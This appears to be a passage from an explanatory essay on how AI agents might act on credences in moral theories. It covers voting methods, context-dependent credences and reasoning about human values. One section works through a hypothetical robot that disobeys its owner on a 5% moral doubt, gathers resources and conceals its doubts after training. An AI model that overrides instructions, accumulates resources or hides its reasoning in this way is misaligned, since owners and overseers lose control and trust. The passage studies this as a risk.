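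The proposal implies that two people could have the same credences in the same moral theories and still rationally want different things, because one of them cares less about morality. An anti-Humean would find this hard to accept. Makins says that the person who cares less may be open to moral criticism but isn't irrational in how she pursues her ends. The proposal allows for the weaker anti-Humean view that judging an act right always provides *some* motivation. If moral judgements necessarily overrode every other motive, swamping would return, though Makins thinks that someone who holds that view has little reason to object to swamping.

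A person can discover d(A | T) by imagining that T is true and noticing how she feels about A, but a new robot has no such desires until its designer supplies them. The designer therefore still has to decide how strongly the robot would want a phone call if wellbeing were what mattered, compared with how strongly it would want no call if wishes were what mattered.

### Letting theories vote

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained some of the first agents to act on credences in moral theories. Each theory scores every action and its immediate outcome, and the designer fixes the credences, perhaps by surveying people. The simplest method rewards the agent with the average score, weighted by credence, which amounts to expected choiceworthiness. Ecoffet and Lehman doubted that utilitarianism and deontology have a common scale, so they also looked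 for methods that give each theory influence in proportion to its credence alone.

In *Nash voting*, each theory has its own voter, a component that learns to get the highest total score on that theory. The voters have equal budgets to spend on votes for or against actions, and the agent weights each voter's votes by its credence in that voter's theory. In *variance voting*, which involves no strategy, the agent estimates each action's future score on each theory, subtracts the average over actions, divides by the typical spread of the scores and multiplies by its credence in the theory.

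Ecoffet and Lehman tested the methods in small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. In one, the agent can push a large man in front of a runaway trolley, divert the trolley towards two people, or let it hit everyone on the main track. The scores below are theirs for the case with ten people on the main track. The last column shows the result of variance voting with equal credences, as if this were the agent's only decision.

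| | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

Neither theory ranks diverting the trolley first, but it is a reasonable compromise, and variance voting selects it. Nash voting almost never did, because each voter spent its whole budget on its favourite action, so the agent followed whichever theory had more credence, even if only slightly more. In a simpler trolley problem, the outcome of Nash voting also did not depend on how many people were in danger. It became somewhat more sensitive to the stakes when each run contained two dilemmas, because the voters learned to save some of their budget for the second.

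Variance voting fails in a different way. Suppose the agent is 80% confident in utilitarianism and can either divert the trolley from five people to one or do nothing. It diverts the trolley. Now suppose it can also pull a lever that would cause a catastrophe, which scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the deontological one. Both theories rank pulling the lever last, but adding this option increases the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that, once normalized, the difference between harming one person and harming five shrinks to about 0.03. The deontological difference between diverting the trolley and doing nothing is about 0.22. This is larger even after weighting by credence, so the agent lets the trolley hit five people.

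These figures again treat the dilemma as a single decision. Ecoffet and Lehman instead average the spread over all the situations the agent meets, but their trained agents had the same problem. They connect it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, unless one voter always decides, no voting system without an element of chance can both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options. Variance voting respects unanimous preferences, and Ecoffet and Lehman suspect, without proving it, that Nash voting instead ignores irrelevant options.

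Disconnecting the lever would change which of the other two actions the agent preferred, without changing any of its beliefs about what is good. So under variance voting, an agent's moral credences don't determine its desires, even together with each theory's evaluation of every outcome. These agents also don't learn values. Ecoffet and Lehman trained them across a wide range of credences so that a designer could adjust the credences later without retraining, but left the question of how an agent might revise its own credences to future work.

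### Credences that depend on the action

Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, propose adjusting moral credences to the circumstances. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital can save either an unconscious patient or a room full of insulin. The country is under blockade, and many people with diabetes may die without the insulin if the blockade lasts. The robot has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. But it has little time or computing power to predict what will happen to the blockade, so its utilitarian score for saving the insulin is unreliable. Szabo and Modgil therefore multiply utilitarianism's credence by 0.1 for that action only. After rescaling, the credences for saving the insulin are 0.13 in utilitarianism and 0.87 in deontology, while those for saving the patient stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

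In a variant of the example, the second theory is a form of utilitarianism that uses rules where it has them. It has a rule about saving lives, which the robot can apply to the patient without much calculation.

| | Score on act utilitarianism | Score on rule-guided theory | Adjusted credences | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the insulin | 1 | 4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Save the patient | 0 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.87 | 2.61 |

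Both theories favour the insulin, but the robot saves the patient. Szabo and Modgil argue that this is acceptable because it resembles Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each group can disappear or reverse when the groups are combined. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a higher proportion of men than of women overall, although most of its departments showed no bias against women. Women had applied more often to the most selective departments.

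The comparison seems to count against them. In the Berkeley case, the overall figures were misleading and the figures for each department were the ones to trust. By the same reasoning, the robot should trust the comparison within each theory, and both theories favour the insulin. The robot also resembles the child who asked the parent with the convenient answer, because its choice of action determines which theory will count most in judging that action. Jeffrey's formula allows P(T | A) to differ between actions only if the action is evidence about which theory is true, and going into one room instead of another is not evidence about whether utilitarianism is true.

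The robot could express its doubts without changing its moral credences. It could stay 60% confident in utilitarianism and become less sure that the blockade will last, which would lower the utilitarian score for saving the insulin. Szabo and Modgil don't claim that agents ought to adjust their credences in the ways they describe. For them, moral credences mainly stand for the proportion of people who favour each theory, and those proportions might well vary with the situation. But the fact that 60% of the public are utilitarians doesn't make the robot 60% confident that utilitarianism is true.

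### When moral beliefs compete with instructions

If a robot's moral credences are its own, it may have a reason to stop doing what people want. Nobody has settled whether there are objective moral facts, so a robot that reasons well should give some credence to the view that there are. People might be wrong about those facts, and then it would be wrong for the robot to always do what they want.

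A robot that maximizes expected choiceworthiness can disobey because of even a small doubt of this kind. Suppose it is 95% sure that it should follow its owner's instruction, and gives 5% credence to a theory on which doing so is gravely wrong. Obeying scores 1 on the first view and −100 on the second, and disobeying scores 0 on both. The expected choiceworthiness of obeying is 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, so the robot disobeys. A more cautious robot might avoid possible moral disasters while collecting resources to use once it had worked out what was right, but this would probably not reassure its owner.

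Training could hide the problem. If philosophical doubts make a system less obedient, training it for obedience will tend to suppress the doubts or teach the system to express them without applying them to its own goals. It might instead teach the system to conceal them. Systems trained this way could be poor at moral reasoning when people want their help with it.

A Humean designer has an answer in principle. The robot in an assistance game has a standing aim to give its owner what she wants, and it can conclude that she is morally mistaken without losing that aim. The conflict arises only if moral beliefs affect the machine's motives. A designer could also have one system study moral philosophy and another carry out instructions without acting on its own moral views. But where training produces the motives, as in large neural networks, designers cannot simply decide to separate those motives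 from the system's moral beliefs. And if anti-Humeans are right that moral beliefs necessarily motivate, any separation would have to prevent the system that carries out instructions from forming any moral beliefs.

### Reasoning from one value to another

Even an obedient machine needs to reason about values. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine can't learn what people want without such reasoning, because people care about far more than their behaviour shows. For example, he has never had to run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way.

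We can make predictions like this because people value many things for the sake of others. Miriam gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu and believes the vaccine will help. According to de Font-Reaulx, vaccination is worth as much to Miriam as she thinks it adds to her chances of getting what she values more basically. Suppose the robot's owner values a good night's sleep at 10 more than a bad one and thinks her tablets raise the chance of one from 0.3 to 0.8. The tablets are then worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her. If she learned that they had stopped working, a robot that had recorded only that she values tablets would keep reminding her to take them, while one that had also recorded why she values them would stop.

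de Font-Reaulx points out that an ordinary utility function leaves this information out. It can represent how much Miriam values being vaccinated and how much she values avoiding flu, but not that she values one because of the other. A machine that follows these connections can also predict what people would want in a catastrophe that has never happened before, where data about past behaviour would be of little use. So training that weakened a system's ability to reason about values might also make it worse at serving people.

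This only partly answers the worry about disobedience. The connections are between means and ends, and de Font-Reaulx quotes Hume's point that such chains of reasons end in something we want for its own sake. A machine can trace these connections in its owner's mind without acquiring any moral views. But doing so can still lead it away from what she says she wants. De Font-Reaulx asks what a machine should do for someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it is nearly harmless. If the robot's owner refuses her tablets because she wrongly thinks they don't work, the robot has to choose between the preference she has and the one she would have if she knew they worked.

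Petersen describes reasoning that goes beyond means and ends. Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. He and his wife scored both options on ten objectives and weighted the objectives. They then acted for a week as if they had decided, to see how well they slept. Petersen illustrates the choice with invented scores:

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
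|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The Raiffas had to find weights for their objectives, just as the lottery winner had to match the scales of her two theories. Petersen thinks some weights would have been better for them than others, because their objectives were all parts of a more complex value, something like happiness, that they hadn't fully worked out. He proposes building machines that blend many simple goals in the same way. Such a machine could help its owner discover what she wants by reasoning like this about her values, but if it reasoned like this about its own values, it might come to want something she had never wanted.
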